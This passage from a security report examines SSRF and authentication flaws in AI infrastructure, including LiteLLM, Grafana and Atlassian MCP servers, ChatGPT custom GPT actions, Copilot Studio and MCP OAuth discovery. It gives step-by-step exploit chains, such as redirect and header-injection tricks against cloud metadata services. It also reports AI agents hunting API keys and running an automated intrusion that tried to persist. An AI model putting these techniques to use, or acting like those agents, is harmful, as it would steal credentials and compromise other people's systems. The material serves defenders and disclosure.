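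The notes are better evidence than a honeypot usually provides because they describe attacks on other people's machines. If the agent recorded the result correctly, a level 2 entry means that somebody's key worked. But language models sometimes report successes they have not had, and Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out that none of this evidence comes from an investigation at a victim. Amazon's finding establishes that the hunt was real and organised, but it is still unknown how many owners lost keys.

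The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) helps explain the demand for model access. ARTEX has no built-in model and has to call an outside one, so anyone who runs it at scale needs steady model access. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. The FBI links ARTEX to thefts, including the theft of about 67,000 people's personal data from South Korean financial institutions. By early November, researchers had also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet.

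Amazon published a second observation on 3 December, from a decoy MCP server. According to *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026), the agent requested the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, picked the one that appeared to return cloud credentials. Within ten seconds it had tested the fake credentials and opened an SSH connection. It carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes, including an attempt to set up scheduled jobs that would preserve its access.

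The decoy's designers had made this easy by offering a tool that handed out credentials, so the speed is weak evidence of how the agent would fare against a well-built server. But if an owner has left such a tool open, an alert that a person reads an hour later will come too late.

### SSRF attempts against model servers

The recorded cases of SSRF range from harmless-looking tests to a probe that preceded a real break-in.

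The other campaign GreyNoise recorded, against decoy Ollama servers, was among the milder ones. Ollama runs language models on its owner's machine and can download new ones from an address in the request. The senders supplied an address they controlled to see whether the server would contact it, and tried the same with webhooks. Neither test reaches internal systems. GreyNoise thought that security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, were probably responsible.

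LMDeploy is an open-source program for running models, including ones that accept pictures, on one's own servers. A user could supply a picture's web address, and LMDeploy would fetch it without checking whether the address was internal (CVE-2026-33626). In April 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded an attack on a decoy less than 13 hours after the flaw became public. In about eight minutes, the attacker pointed the image loader at Amazon's metadata service and at databases behind the server. Because the target was a decoy, this counts only as an attempted attack.

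The RAGFlow break-in, also in Microsoft's report, is the confirmed compromise that comes closest to SSRF. RAGFlow is a program that lets a language model answer questions from an organisation's documents. Microsoft recorded the RAGFlow server fetching an address supplied by the attacker, which belonged to a testing service that logs incoming requests. Several days later, the attacker ran code on the same server.

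Microsoft calls the first step "possible SSRF" and does not say that it led to the second. It names several flaws that may have let the attacker run code, but has low confidence about which one did, if any. The attacker most likely used the fetch to find out whether the server was worth returning to. An owner who noticed the unusual outgoing request would have had several days to act.

The RAGFlow intruder targeted provider keys instead of installing a miner. They altered the program to send them a copy of every key entered in its settings, and made the change load each time RAGFlow started. Replacing the keys, the usual response to a theft, would have given the intruder the new ones too, so an owner who suspects a leak needs to remove the altered files before entering new keys.

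Microsoft recommends keeping management pages off the internet, giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit, and storing provider keys in a secret store instead of environment variables. It also recommends blocking all outgoing connections except to approved destinations. This egress filtering suits a model gateway like LiteLLM better than a browsing agent, because the gateway needs to reach only a few providers and its own database. Strict rules would have blocked the download in stage 2 of the LiteLLM intrusion and the test request from RAGFlow. They would also stop a redirected LiteLLM request from sending a provider's key to an unapproved server.

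The rules have to cover DNS as well. The LiteLLM intruder's software also sent signals inside the domain names it looked up, and a firewall that checks only web connections lets those lookups through.

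## Grafana's and Atlassian's MCP servers: a request header chooses the destination

Many MCP servers connect agents to a single product. For example, when a user asks an agent about last night's outage, the agent calls a tool, and the MCP server turns the call into a request to the company's monitoring system. Normally the operator puts that system's web address and an access token in the MCP server's settings, and callers can't change either.

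This is awkward for an organisation that runs many copies of the product, such as a hosting company with a separate monitoring site for each customer, because it would need one MCP server per site. The alternative is a single MCP server, with the destination site specified in each request. Grafana Labs, which makes the monitoring program Grafana, describes this setup for a large fleet in *Command-line flags*. A reverse proxy determines which site the user may contact and adds two headers to the request, one with the site's address and one with a token for that site.

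The design is safe only if nobody except the proxy can set those headers. Anyone who can connect to the MCP server directly can also set them and choose where it sends requests. In 2026, researchers found this flaw in Grafana's own MCP server and in a popular community-built one for Atlassian's products. Neither server required callers to log in.

The language model fills in a tool's arguments, but the client program or a proxy sets the headers. So an attacker normally can't exploit such a header by planting text for the model to read, and needs a connection to the server instead. *Breaking the Control Plane*, a TROOPERS conference talk on the Atlassian flaws, points out that the server processes these headers before any tool's code runs, so a reviewer who reads only the tools will miss the problem.

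### CVE-2026-15583: Grafana's token goes to the caller

Grafana collects measurements and logs from an organisation's systems and displays them on dashboards. Its MCP server has more than 1.9 million downloads from Docker Hub, according to *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026). The server logs in to Grafana with a service-account token, a credential that belongs to a program instead of a person.

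A thief could use that token to do anything the operator gave it permission to do. The project's PyPI description, *Grafana MCP server*, suggests Grafana's built-in Editor role for operators who don't want to choose detailed permissions. That role gives broad read and write access, so a thief could alter dashboards as well as read them.

The X-Grafana-URL header specified the Grafana site. The developers had already changed how the server handled this header in April 2026. According to NewReleases' *github grafana/mcp-grafana v0.12.0*, that version began rejecting addresses containing a username and password, and malformed addresses no longer crashed the program. Neither change limited which hosts the address could point to.

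An attack on the server worked like this:

1. A stranger connects to the MCP server, calls a tool and puts the address of their own machine in the header.
2. The server treats that machine as the Grafana site. It sends the request there and attaches its service-account token, as it would for the real site.
3. The stranger's machine records the token.
4. The stranger uses the token to log in to the real Grafana, if they can reach it.

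Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (15 July 2026) calls this a confused-deputy flaw and rates it 8.6 out of 10. The flaw resembles the one in LiteLLM that sent a model provider's API key to a server the attacker chose.

The fix withheld the token whenever the header named a different host. But Grafana Labs had also warned that attackers could send requests to internal services, including cloud metadata services. Withholding the token didn't protect those services, because they don't use Grafana tokens.

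Grafana Labs' advisory lists 0.17.1 as the first fixed version, but the threat-tracking service OffSeq lists that version as still affected. The advisory is more likely to be right, because Grafana Labs wrote the fix. OffSeq had recorded no attacks on this flaw as of late November 2026, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, since its sensors cover only some of the internet's traffic.

### CVE-2026-19516: the destination is still free

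Ariel Fogel, who had earlier examined OpenClaw's gateway with Eilon Cohen, tested what remained. He used grafana_api_request, a tool that lets an agent call any part of Grafana's API, so it must let the caller choose the request's method, path and body. Because the caller could also choose the destination, the tool worked as a general-purpose web client inside the operator's network.

Fogel set up a decoy internal service and had the MCP server send it a POST request. The decoy received the body he had chosen but not the Grafana token, so the July fix worked as intended. The MCP server then returned the decoy's reply to him, which makes this readable SSRF.

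He reported the flaw on 2 August. Grafana Labs accepted the report on 10 August and released version 1.1.0 the same day. On 11 August it published *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026), which rates the flaw 9.1.

The August rating is higher than July's mainly because it adds small losses of integrity and availability. It also assumes that the attacker already has low-level privileges, while July's assumed none. July's assumption is more realistic, because the server had no login of its own for callers before version 1.1.0. Using that assumption in August would have raised the score to 9.9.

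Version 1.1.0 fixed the flaw by removing the header. NewReleases' *github grafana/mcp-grafana v1.1.0* calls it "undocumented", so the developers could reasonably expect few users to miss it. A later release restored it as an option that is off by default, evidently because some users did miss it.

| Version | How the server treats X-Grafana-URL |
|---|---|
| 0.12.0, April 2026 | Rejects malformed addresses and embedded passwords |
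| 0.17.1, by July 2026 | Withholds its own token from other hosts |
| 1.1.0, August 2026 | Ignores the header |
| Later releases | Ignores the header unless the operator enables it |

With the option on, a caller who names a site must also supply a token for it, and the server never sends its own credentials to that site. It doesn't follow redirects away from that site. The operator can add a list of permitted addresses, which the server matches exactly.

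That list is optional, and without it the SSRF flaw returns. An attacker can make up a token, and an internal service that doesn't use Grafana tokens will ignore it and answer the request. Grafana Labs warns about this, and the server logs a security error at startup if the list is missing. The company also advises operators to have their proxy strip any such headers that callers send, and to restrict the server's outgoing connections with a firewall or similar control.

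### A session identifier is not a login

Fogel's second report concerned who could call the tools. Earlier versions of MCP let a server give each client a session identifier during the opening handshake. The client then sent the identifier in a header on later requests so that the server could group them by session.

Grafana's server checked only the format of a request's identifier. It rejected requests whose identifier was missing or malformed, which could look like a login check from outside. Fogel generated a correctly formatted identifier on his own computer, and the server accepted it despite never having issued it. He could then list and call the tools, and his decoy Grafana received requests carrying the server's token.

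The server is built on the open-source library mcp-go, whose default identifiers are random values in the standard UUID format. In an earlier version of the documentation on pkg.go.dev, the library's developers call this default insecure. They also describe a validation function that may return an error if the format is wrong or a lookup fails. A format check is easier to run because the server doesn't need to keep a record of the identifiers it has issued, but it can't distinguish one the server issued from an invented one in the right format.

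Fogel had found a similar problem in the MCP server for the Dolt database. The server appeared to reject callers who had not logged in, but it still ran their tool calls.

A stricter check would have helped Grafana's users very little, though, because the server gave a valid identifier to anyone who completed the handshake. The underlying problem was that the server didn't require a login. Grafana Labs told Fogel that it regarded adding one as a security improvement rather than a fix for a vulnerability. That is defensible for a program meant for a developer's own machine, but less so when Grafana Labs also ships it in a container that listens on 0.0.0.0.

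Session identifiers can cause a different flaw on servers that do have a login. GitLab's *CVE-2026-67431* (2026) describes a case in the MCP software kit for the Ruby programming language. The kit didn't check who was presenting an identifier, so an attacker who stole one could run tools in the victim's session, and the victim would have had trouble noticing. Checking the identifier against a list of valid ones doesn't stop this attack, because the stolen identifier is genuine.

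The server has to check that a session identifier belongs to the user who supplies it. In July 2026, the content-management company Sanity changed its MCP server to tie each session to the user who logged in, so another user can't take over or end the session by supplying its identifier (Sanity, *Security hardening for sessions, docs paths, and schema validation*, 2026).

MCP's developers have since decided to drop sessions. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, argues that sessions meant different things in different client programs. For example, ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call, while many desktop programs kept one open until the user quit. Under the new design, a server that needs to keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an ordinary identifier for it, which the model passes back as an argument.

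Those identifiers will end up in chat logs and prompts, where other people may see them. Alexander therefore advises that servers with a login check the user's permission on every call. A server without a login can check only whether the caller has the identifier, so its identifiers should be too long to guess and should expire. The change removes one thing developers could mistake for a login but doesn't require them to add a real one.

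### Who can call Grafana's server now

Version 1.1.0 lets the operator set a token that callers must present. The server then rejects anyone without it before running a tool. If the operator sets no token, what happens depends on the binding address:

| How the server runs | With no caller token |
|---|---|
| stdio, the default for the program itself | Starts normally, since no other machine can connect |
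| Network transport on a loopback address | Starts normally |
| Network transport on any other address, as in the Docker image | Starts, but logs a security error |

Grafana Labs still allows the last case to avoid breaking existing installations, but plans to have a future major release of the server refuse to start in that case. Other developers have been stricter. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49257* describes the MCP server for the Pinot database, which accepted tool calls from any machine that could reach it. A May 2026 fix changed the server's default address to 127.0.0.1 and made it refuse to start on a network address without a login. OpenClaw's gateway had a similar rule in January.

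Grafana's rule depends only on the binding address, which leaves a gap. If an operator puts a reverse proxy in front of a server on loopback, anyone who can reach the proxy may be able to call the tools, and the server logs no error. The underlying library added a check against DNS rebinding that could break this setup by rejecting loopback requests that carry an outside host name. But NewReleases' *github grafana/mcp-grafana v1.2.0* advises affected operators to have the proxy change the host name to "localhost". This makes the proxy work again and leaves the caller token as the MCP server's only check on who is calling.

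### Why IMDSv2 did not stop the attack

Amazon designed IMDSv2, the two-step version of its metadata service, to resist attackers who can choose a web address and little else. Grafana's tool gave the caller much more control:

| What IMDSv2 requires | Most SSRF flaws | Grafana's tool before 1.1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A PUT request for a token | Send only GET requests | Caller chooses the method |
| A header stating how long the token should last | Don't let the caller add headers | Caller can add headers |
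| Reading the token in the reply | Possible only if the flaw is readable | Server returns the reply |
| A second request with the token in a header | Don't let the caller add headers | Caller can add headers |

Fogel tested this on a decoy that imitated the exchange. His first request obtained a token, and his second used it to retrieve fake credentials. IMDSv2's check for an X-Forwarded-For header does little to prevent this, because Grafana's tool built a new request with the headers the caller chose.

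The trade publication SC Media says the test showed how an attacker could get credentials from Amazon's metadata service in certain setups. But Fogel contacted only decoys, and he states that the result does not mean every Grafana MCP server could reach a metadata service. A server on a laptop has no metadata service to reach. On a rented machine, the operator may have blocked the service's address or never assigned the machine a role, leaving no credentials to steal.

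Amazon's default limit of one hop may have protected some of the others, because a container with its own virtual network usually adds a hop. Grafana's Docker image, the form of the server most likely to be exposed to a network, often runs in such a container. But many operators remove this protection by raising the limit to two so that their containers can use the metadata service.

Requiring IMDSv2 is still worthwhile. Developers can preserve its protection by letting callers choose methods and headers only when a tool needs them, as Fogel recommends. Grafana's tool needed to let callers choose the method, so it was better to restrict the destination.

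### mcp-atlassian: from the local network to running code

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. It had no official MCP server that users could run on their own machines, so developers turned to community projects. The most popular was mcp-atlassian, with over four million downloads and more than 40 tools. Pluto Security found mcp-atlassian in almost every environment it examined and decided to look for flaws in the server.

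The server could run over stdio or HTTP. Over HTTP, it listened on the wildcard address by default and required no login. A developer who switched to HTTP to connect a code editor would also have opened the server to other machines on the network, probably without realising it.

Pluto Security found two flaws. The first, CVE-2026-27826, rated 8.2, is an SSRF flaw similar to Grafana's. Callers could name the Jira or Confluence site in a header, and the server didn't check the address. The server required an access token for that site, but the caller supplied the token and could make it up. Unlike Grafana's first flaw, which revealed the service-account token, this one therefore didn't reveal the owner's Atlassian token.

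The second vulnerability, CVE-2026-27825 (rated 9.1), is in the tool that downloads Confluence attachments. The caller chose where to save the file, and the server would write to any location its permissions allowed, overwriting any existing file.

With both flaws, someone on the same network could run their own code on the developer's computer:

1. The attacker scans the network and finds the server.
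2. They open a session, for which they need no password.
3. They call the download tool, name their own machine as the Confluence site, and choose a location from which the developer's computer will later run the file.
4. The server fetches the attacker's file and saves it there. The code runs the next time the computer uses that file, for example when the developer opens a terminal.

Pluto Security counts this as two requests, presumably one to open the session and one to call the tool. Its researchers first considered using prompt injection to trigger the unsafe download, but that depends on the model following the injected instructions. The wildcard address let the attacker call the tool directly, so prompt injection was unnecessary.

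The attacker could also steal files, because the upload tools would read any file that the server's account could open. For example, the attacker could have the server send the developer's passwords and keys to a fake Confluence site. This changes nothing on the computer, and the outgoing request looks like ordinary Atlassian traffic.

According to Pluto Security's summary, the attacker's code runs as root, but whether it does depends on how the server is run. If a developer starts the server from their own account, the attacker gets that account's permissions, which are still enough to read most of the developer's files and keys. In a container, the server often runs as root, but normally only inside the container, so the attacker might need another flaw to reach the host.

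Many public networks would also have stopped the attack because they keep guests' devices from contacting one another, and a laptop's firewall might have blocked the connection. Pluto Security's example of shared Wi-Fi in an airport or coffee shop is therefore less worrying than its example of a cloud network. A team there might run one mcp-atlassian server for everybody, and an intruder who controlled any other container on the network could attack it. Pluto Security had seen no real attacks by the time it published its findings.

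### The fix in version 0.17.0

Pluto Security first contacted the project on 10 February 2026 and submitted full reports on 19 February, after the project's sole lead maintainer had turned on private reporting. He released version 0.17.0 five days later, on 24 February.

The new version checks both the destination and the place where a download is saved:

- It rejects site addresses that lead to internal machines, and checks redirects in the same way. Operators can also list the domains they want to allow.
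- It works out the real location of a download, following any links between folders, and refuses to save outside a base folder.

The attacker's machine in the example has a private address, so the first check stops the attack. It wouldn't stop an attacker who put the fake Confluence site on a public server, unless the operator had listed the allowed domains. The second check would still limit where the file can go. But the base folder defaults to the folder where the operator started the server, so if that was their home folder, an attacker could replace the files there. A separate, empty folder is safer.

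Pluto Security describes the location check only for downloads. If the upload tools lacked this check in version 0.17.0, an attacker could still have sent private files to a public server. Neither of the two patches Pluto Security describes adds a login or changes the wildcard address, so operators who use HTTP have to restrict access themselves.

Some users may also have updated without getting the fix. When Pluto Security published its findings, the copies of mcp-atlassian on Docker Hub and MCP Hub were four months old and still vulnerable, although the project's own container image had the new version.

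### Logins compared with destination checks

The table shows which attacks each of two defenses would have stopped on its own: requiring a login, and sending requests only to sites the server's operator had approved.

| Attack | Login only | Approved destinations only |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger uses the server's own account to read Grafana or Jira | Stopped | Not stopped |
| A stranger collects Grafana's service-account token | Stopped | Stopped |
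| A stranger reads an internal service through Grafana's server | Stopped | Stopped |
| A user with a valid login does either of the last two | Not stopped | Stopped |
| A neighbour plants a file from their own machine through mcp-atlassian | Stopped | Stopped |
| A poisoned document persuades the model to save a Confluence attachment in a dangerous place | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Requiring a login was the more urgent measure for a server open to a network, because it would have blocked every attack by a stranger. But it would not stop an employee, or an intruder with an employee's stolen token. A shared Grafana server may have hundreds of legitimate callers, few of whom should be able to read the company's internal databases or obtain the server's cloud credentials.

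Restricting the servers to approved destinations would have removed the SSRF flaws for everyone, but a stranger could still have used all the tools on the approved site. On an open mcp-atlassian server, they could have read the company's Jira tasks and changed them with the owner's permissions. They could also have copied private files from the developer's computer into the company's real Confluence, where colleagues might see them.

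A login and a list of approved sites don't stop the poisoned document, because the call comes from a legitimate user's agent and the attachment comes from the approved Confluence site. Only the check on where the file is saved can stop it. Listening only on loopback wouldn't stop it either, although it would have kept the neighbour out of mcp-atlassian. A server shared by a whole team can't listen only on loopback, so its operator needs both the login and the list.

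## Custom GPTs, Copilot Studio and sign-in discovery: addresses supplied during set-up

An agent often gets addresses before anyone gives it a task. The person who builds it might enter the address of a weather service it should call, or a server it connects to might send it a login address. The machine that runs the agent then sends requests to these addresses, and it may be able to reach systems that the person or the server can't.

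Many platforms check these addresses, but researchers got past several of the checks with an HTTP redirect. A web server can answer a request with a status code such as 301 or 302 and a new address, which most client software then requests automatically. If a platform checks only the address a customer enters, the customer can enter the address of their own server, which passes the check, and have that server redirect the platform to an internal address.

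### Custom GPTs: an API key named "Metadata"

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose. Its creator can add "actions", which describe an outside service so that ChatGPT can call it during a conversation. OpenAI's servers make the calls. In November 2025, Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, published details of an SSRF flaw he found in this feature while building a custom GPT, according to SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure*.

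Krut wanted to reach the metadata service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where this part of ChatGPT ran. Azure's service uses the same address as Amazon's and issues access tokens for a machine's "managed identity", Azure's equivalent of a role. Two rules stood in his way:

- OpenAI accepted only HTTPS addresses for actions, and the metadata service uses plain HTTP.
- Azure's metadata service rejects any request that lacks the header "Metadata: true". This stops attackers who control a web address and nothing else.

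Krut explained in his write-up how he got past both. He entered an HTTPS address that redirected to the metadata service, and OpenAI's software followed the redirect without applying the HTTPS rule again. He supplied the header through the action's login settings. Services expect API keys in differently named headers, so OpenAI let creators choose the name. Krut named his "Metadata" and entered "true" as the key.

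The metadata service returned an access token for OpenAI's managed identity. SecurityWeek reports that Krut could have used it to get into the Azure infrastructure behind ChatGPT. The extent of his access would have depended on the permissions OpenAI had given that identity, and the token alone doesn't show that they were broad.

Azure's header rule is weaker than Amazon's IMDSv2 because an attacker only needs to be able to set one header, and many products have a good reason to let users do that.

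Krut reported the flaw through OpenAI's bug bounty programme. OpenAI rated it high severity and patched it quickly, according to SecurityWeek, which could not establish whether he received a reward.

A similar feature in LibreChat, an open-source program modelled on ChatGPT, could be exploited without a redirect. According to *CVE-2025-69222* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, LibreChat 0.8.1-rc2 by default put no limits on where actions could connect. Agents could therefore reach internal components, including a document-search component in LibreChat's standard Docker set-up.

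### Copilot Studio: one bypass, several Microsoft products

Researchers at Tenable had used the same kind of redirect against Microsoft more than a year before Krut's disclosure. *SSRF Security Feature Bypass in Azure AI and ML Studios* (2024) describes a feature that let customers connect outside data to Microsoft's machine-learning tools. Microsoft blocked requests to loopback, but a redirect bypassed the block and returned a page of measurements that could reveal other internal machines. Microsoft told Tenable on 4 June 2024 that it had dealt with the problem.

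On 21 June, Tenable reported the same bypass in Copilot Studio, where Microsoft's customers build their own chat agents. A customer can make an agent send a web request whenever a user types a certain phrase, and can set the request's headers. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* explains how its researchers, among them Evan Grant, got from there to an internal database:

1. They pointed the request at the metadata service and got an error. Writing the address as a single decimal number failed too, as did using a domain name that resolved to it.
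2. They pointed the request at their own server, which redirected it to the metadata service. The error changed to code 400, "bad request", a sign that the request had probably arrived but was missing something.
3. They added the "Metadata" header. However, Copilot Studio automatically added an X-Forwarded-For header, and Azure's metadata service refuses requests that carry one, much as IMDSv2 does.
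4. They found that Copilot Studio accepted line breaks inside a header's value. In HTTP, a blank line marks the end of the headers. By putting extra line breaks after "true", they pushed X-Forwarded-For into the body of the request, where the metadata service ignored it.
5. The agent displayed the metadata in the chat. The researchers then obtained an access token the same way and used it to list the Azure resources that Copilot Studio's identity could manage. One was a Cosmos DB database, and the token also gave them its master keys.
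6. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's own addresses. Copilot Studio had such an address, so they sent their query through the agent and got a valid reply.

Microsoft's filter recognised the metadata address even in an unusual format or behind a domain name, which simpler filters miss. But it evidently didn't run again after a redirect, so a redirect could bypass it.

Besides the metadata service and the database, Tenable could reach other machines on Copilot Studio's local network without restriction. The keys allowed reading and writing, but Tenable reports only that a query returned a valid reply and doesn't say what the database contained.

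The risk was greater because customers shared these systems. Tenable repeated the test from several customer accounts and found the same infrastructure behind each. Its researchers saw no other customer's data immediately within reach, but an intruder who altered a shared database might have disrupted the service for every customer. Capital One's firewall put the bank's own data at risk when it relayed a forged request, whereas one customer's Copilot Studio agent could put other customers at risk, and those customers had no setting that would have protected them.

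According to The Hacker News' *Copilot Studio Vulnerability* (2024), CVE-2024-38206 has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, and Microsoft described the attacker as "authenticated" in its advisory of 6 August 2024. The login requirement is a small obstacle because the service is open to any paying customer.

According to Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio SSRF* (2024), the company reported a "potential bypass" on 2 July and noticed on 18 July that Microsoft had begun to release fixes, which eventually reached every affected service and region. Customers didn't have to do anything. Tenable gives no technical details of the fix, so it is unclear whether Microsoft started checking redirects, stopped accepting line breaks in headers, or both. Tenable also complained that Microsoft had published its advisory without coordinating with the researchers.

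Tenable had also used the redirect against Azure Health Bot, another Microsoft product. Microsoft's teams probably maintained separate filters, so fixing one would not have fixed the others.

### How an MCP server tells a client where to log in

An MCP client has to work with servers its developers have never heard of, so it can't know in advance where each one handles logins. The server tells it. Model Context Protocol (2025) sets out the procedure, which uses OAuth:

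1. The client contacts the MCP server. The server replies with error 401, meaning that the client has to log in, and can include the address of a metadata document in a header.
2. The client fetches that document, which names an authorization server, the service that handles logins.
3. The client fetches a second document from the authorization server. It lists the addresses for registering a client, logging in and collecting an access token.
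4. The client registers if it needs to, opens the login page in the user's browser, and exchanges the result for a token.

The client has to send requests to addresses it has just received from a stranger. A hostile MCP server can supply internal addresses at several points:

| Address the hostile server supplies | What the client sends | When |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata document | A GET request to any address | As soon as it connects |
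| Authorization server | A GET request to any machine, with a path largely fixed by the standard | Before the user logs in |
| Registration address | A POST request to any address | Before the user logs in, if the client registers automatically |
| Token address | A POST request to any address | After the user logs in |

The POST requests are the more dangerous ones, because internal services are more likely to change something in response.

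Penetration tester Elliot Belt demonstrated the first row in *MCP SSRF via OAuth PRM Discovery*, using three programs on one computer: a hostile MCP server, a client built with MCP's official Python kit, and a decoy standing in for an internal service. The client's settings contained only the hostile server's address, but when the client received the 401 reply, it immediately sent a request to the decoy. Belt found the same missing check in the code of the official TypeScript kit. He also lists Claude Desktop and Claude Code as vulnerable, but the demonstration used a purpose-built client, so that claim is an inference from the shared code.

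This SSRF is blind by default, because the internal service replies only to the client. Belt points out that a client with detailed logging might write credentials to its logs, but the attacker would still need a way to read them. Timing is a more practical leak, because if the first address fails, the Python kit appears to try a standard address on the hostile server next, and the server's operator can measure the delay before that request arrives.

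Belt suggests that the client should fetch the metadata document only from the MCP server's own origin, and argues that the specification already requires this. The November 2025 edition, which Belt's client used, has no such rule in its discovery instructions and requires clients to use the address in the header whenever there is one. Belt's fix would stop the attack in the demonstration, but Belt is wrong that it "blocks every variant". A hostile server could host the metadata document itself, pass the check, and name an internal machine as the authorization server. A same-origin rule can't apply to the authorization server, since the specification allows it to belong to a separate organisation.

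### ToolHive: the request comes from outside the sandbox

ToolHive is a program that runs each MCP server in an isolated container, on the assumption that any of them may be hostile. Miggo's *Security Advisory* (2026) shows that sign-in discovery bypassed this isolation, because ToolHive's main process ran it on the host machine, outside any container.

ToolHive required HTTPS for the metadata document's address but, like OpenAI, checked only the initial address and not where it redirected. In Miggo's test, a hostile MCP server gave an HTTPS address that redirected to an imitation metadata service over plain HTTP, and ToolHive followed the redirect. The flaw was still present in version 0.29.3 in mid-June 2026.

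ToolHive already had code that could have prevented this. One function rejected internal addresses, and the client registration code refused redirects, but the discovery code did neither. An automated checker had also warned about three of the requests, but the developers silenced the warnings, commenting that the addresses came from ToolHive's own configuration or from the MCP server's endpoint. However, the metadata address is supplied by whichever server the user chooses to add.

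What an attacker gains from a redirected discovery request depends partly on the cloud provider, because the attacker can't add headers to it:

| Metadata service | What a request needs | Would it answer a redirected discovery request? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, original version | An ordinary GET request | Yes |
| Amazon, IMDSv2 | A token obtained with a PUT request | No |
| Google | A particular header | No |
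| Azure | The "Metadata" header, and no X-Forwarded-For | No |

The header rule that failed to protect OpenAI and Copilot Studio should therefore work here. Miggo writes that Amazon's original service "returns IAM credentials directly", but it returns them to ToolHive, so the hostile server would still need a way to extract them.

Corgea's *Spring AI MCP Security* describes the same mistake in another client, a security add-on for Spring AI, which is a Java toolkit for building AI applications. The add-on didn't check the addresses it received from MCP servers or authorization servers. The flaw affected only installations that had turned on automatic client registration. Rapid7 lists its severity as 6.5 out of 10 and version 0.1.9 as the fix.

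### What the guidance asks, and how the maintainers responded

Model Context Protocol's security guide now covers this attack. Clients "deployed to a server" must consider SSRF and take appropriate measures against it. The individual measures are recommendations, and the right combination depends on the network:

- Require HTTPS for all sign-in addresses, except loopback addresses during development.
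- Block private, loopback and link-local addresses, using an established library instead of home-made code.
- Apply the same checks to every redirect, or stop following redirects automatically.
- Send discovery requests through a proxy that refuses internal destinations.

The guide also warns that a domain name may resolve to a different address by the time the client connects. Requiring HTTPS helps because metadata services and many internal systems use plain HTTP, but as OpenAI and ToolHive found, it does little if a redirect can switch the request to HTTP.

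The guide's one firm requirement does not apply to clients on users' own computers, but its recommendations on HTTPS, address ranges and redirects do. Some developers go further than the guide. For example, the documentation for ExMCP, a library for the Elixir programming language, says it checks every address at every redirect and refuses to follow redirects to another site unless the developer has approved that site.

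Authorization servers can have the same problem when clients supply the address. Under a newer registration method, a client identifies itself with a web address and the authorization server fetches the document there, so a hostile client can supply an internal address. *Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, recommends that authorization servers take this risk into account.

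Belt had reported the client flaw to Anthropic, which closed the report as a duplicate of one it was already tracking. Belt reasonably took this as confirmation that the flaw was real and published the details, although no fix was public yet. Belt's *MCP OAuth Metadata Bypass* describes a second report that ended the same way. In that attack, the hostile server sends the user to a genuine login page but gives its own address as the place to collect the token, so the client sends it the login code. Anthropic confirmed Belt's analysis. The July 2026 specification calls this a mix-up attack and requires clients to defend against it.

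Anthropic's disclosure programme stopped covering MCP's code on 19 February 2026, and researchers now report flaws to the affected project on GitHub. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* requires the maintainers who receive a report to check whether the other official kits share the flaw and to try to release the fixes together. This coordination is useful for sign-in discovery, where the Python and TypeScript kits had the same gap.

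### A provider's network and a user's laptop

The same kind of forged request is worth much more on some machines than on others.

| | Custom GPTs and Copilot Studio | MCP client on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to be tricked | Nobody, since the attacker builds the agent | The user, who has to connect to the hostile server |
| Internal targets | The metadata service, databases and other machines of the provider | Programs on the laptop, the home router, the office network |
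| Control over headers | Some | None |
| Who sees the reply | The attacker, in the chat | Normally only the client |
| Who could be harmed | Potentially many customers | One user, or their employer |
| Who has to fix it | The provider, once for everybody | The client's developer, and then each user who updates |

A laptop has no cloud metadata service, the most valuable target. The attacker can still send blind requests to programs that listen on loopback, and some act on a plain GET request. The permission prompts in Chrome and Firefox don't help, because the MCP client sends the request without a browser. A work laptop connected to its company's private network is more useful to an attacker, since a forged request can reach whatever the laptop can.

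The SSRF flaw gives an attacker almost nothing new if the hostile MCP server runs over stdio on the user's laptop, because the user has already started the attacker's program, which can contact internal addresses without going through the client.

An MCP client on a cloud server is closer to Copilot Studio. If a company lets its customers connect an agent to any MCP server, an attacker can sign up and add a hostile one without tricking anyone. The request then comes from the company's network, which may contain a metadata service and other customers' systems.

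## Fetch tools at Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan: checking where a URL leads

Some MCP servers are built to fetch any URL, or web address, that an agent gives them, so their developers can't restrict them to one approved site, as Grafana Labs could with its server. The code has to check whether an address, which may have come from a poisoned web page, leads to an internal machine.

### MarkItDown: a flaw in the tool or in the deployment?

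Microsoft's open-source program MarkItDown converts documents and web pages to Markdown, a plain-text format that language models read easily. According to Socket's package listing *markitdown-mcp*, the program's MCP server offers agents a single tool, which takes one address beginning with http:, https:, file: or data:. The tool fetches http: and https: addresses over a network and reads file: addresses from the disk of the machine running the server.

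In January 2026 BlueRock reported that the tool put no limits on those addresses. *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* says that BlueRock's researchers gave a MarkItDown server the address of Amazon's metadata service, and the server fetched the credentials for the machine's role and returned them to the agent. This is readable SSRF, because the tool is designed to return what it fetches.

MarkItDown's caller controls only the address it fetches, so the attack fails on machines that require IMDSv2. Petri writes that most of Amazon's virtual machines still relied on IMDSv1, but gives no figure. The attack also requires the machine to have a role, and *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* argues that a Markdown converter doesn't need one. That is hard to dispute, but removing the role does not protect the other internal systems the server can reach.

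Microsoft did not accept that this was a serious flaw. A spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading, in a statement Petri quotes, that the attack required a user to "deliberately employ the feature" in a way Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft gave a similar answer to a different complaint, according to OX Security's *MCP Security Alert*. When OX Security told Microsoft in December 2025 that the tool could read files, Microsoft replied that this was "working as designed".

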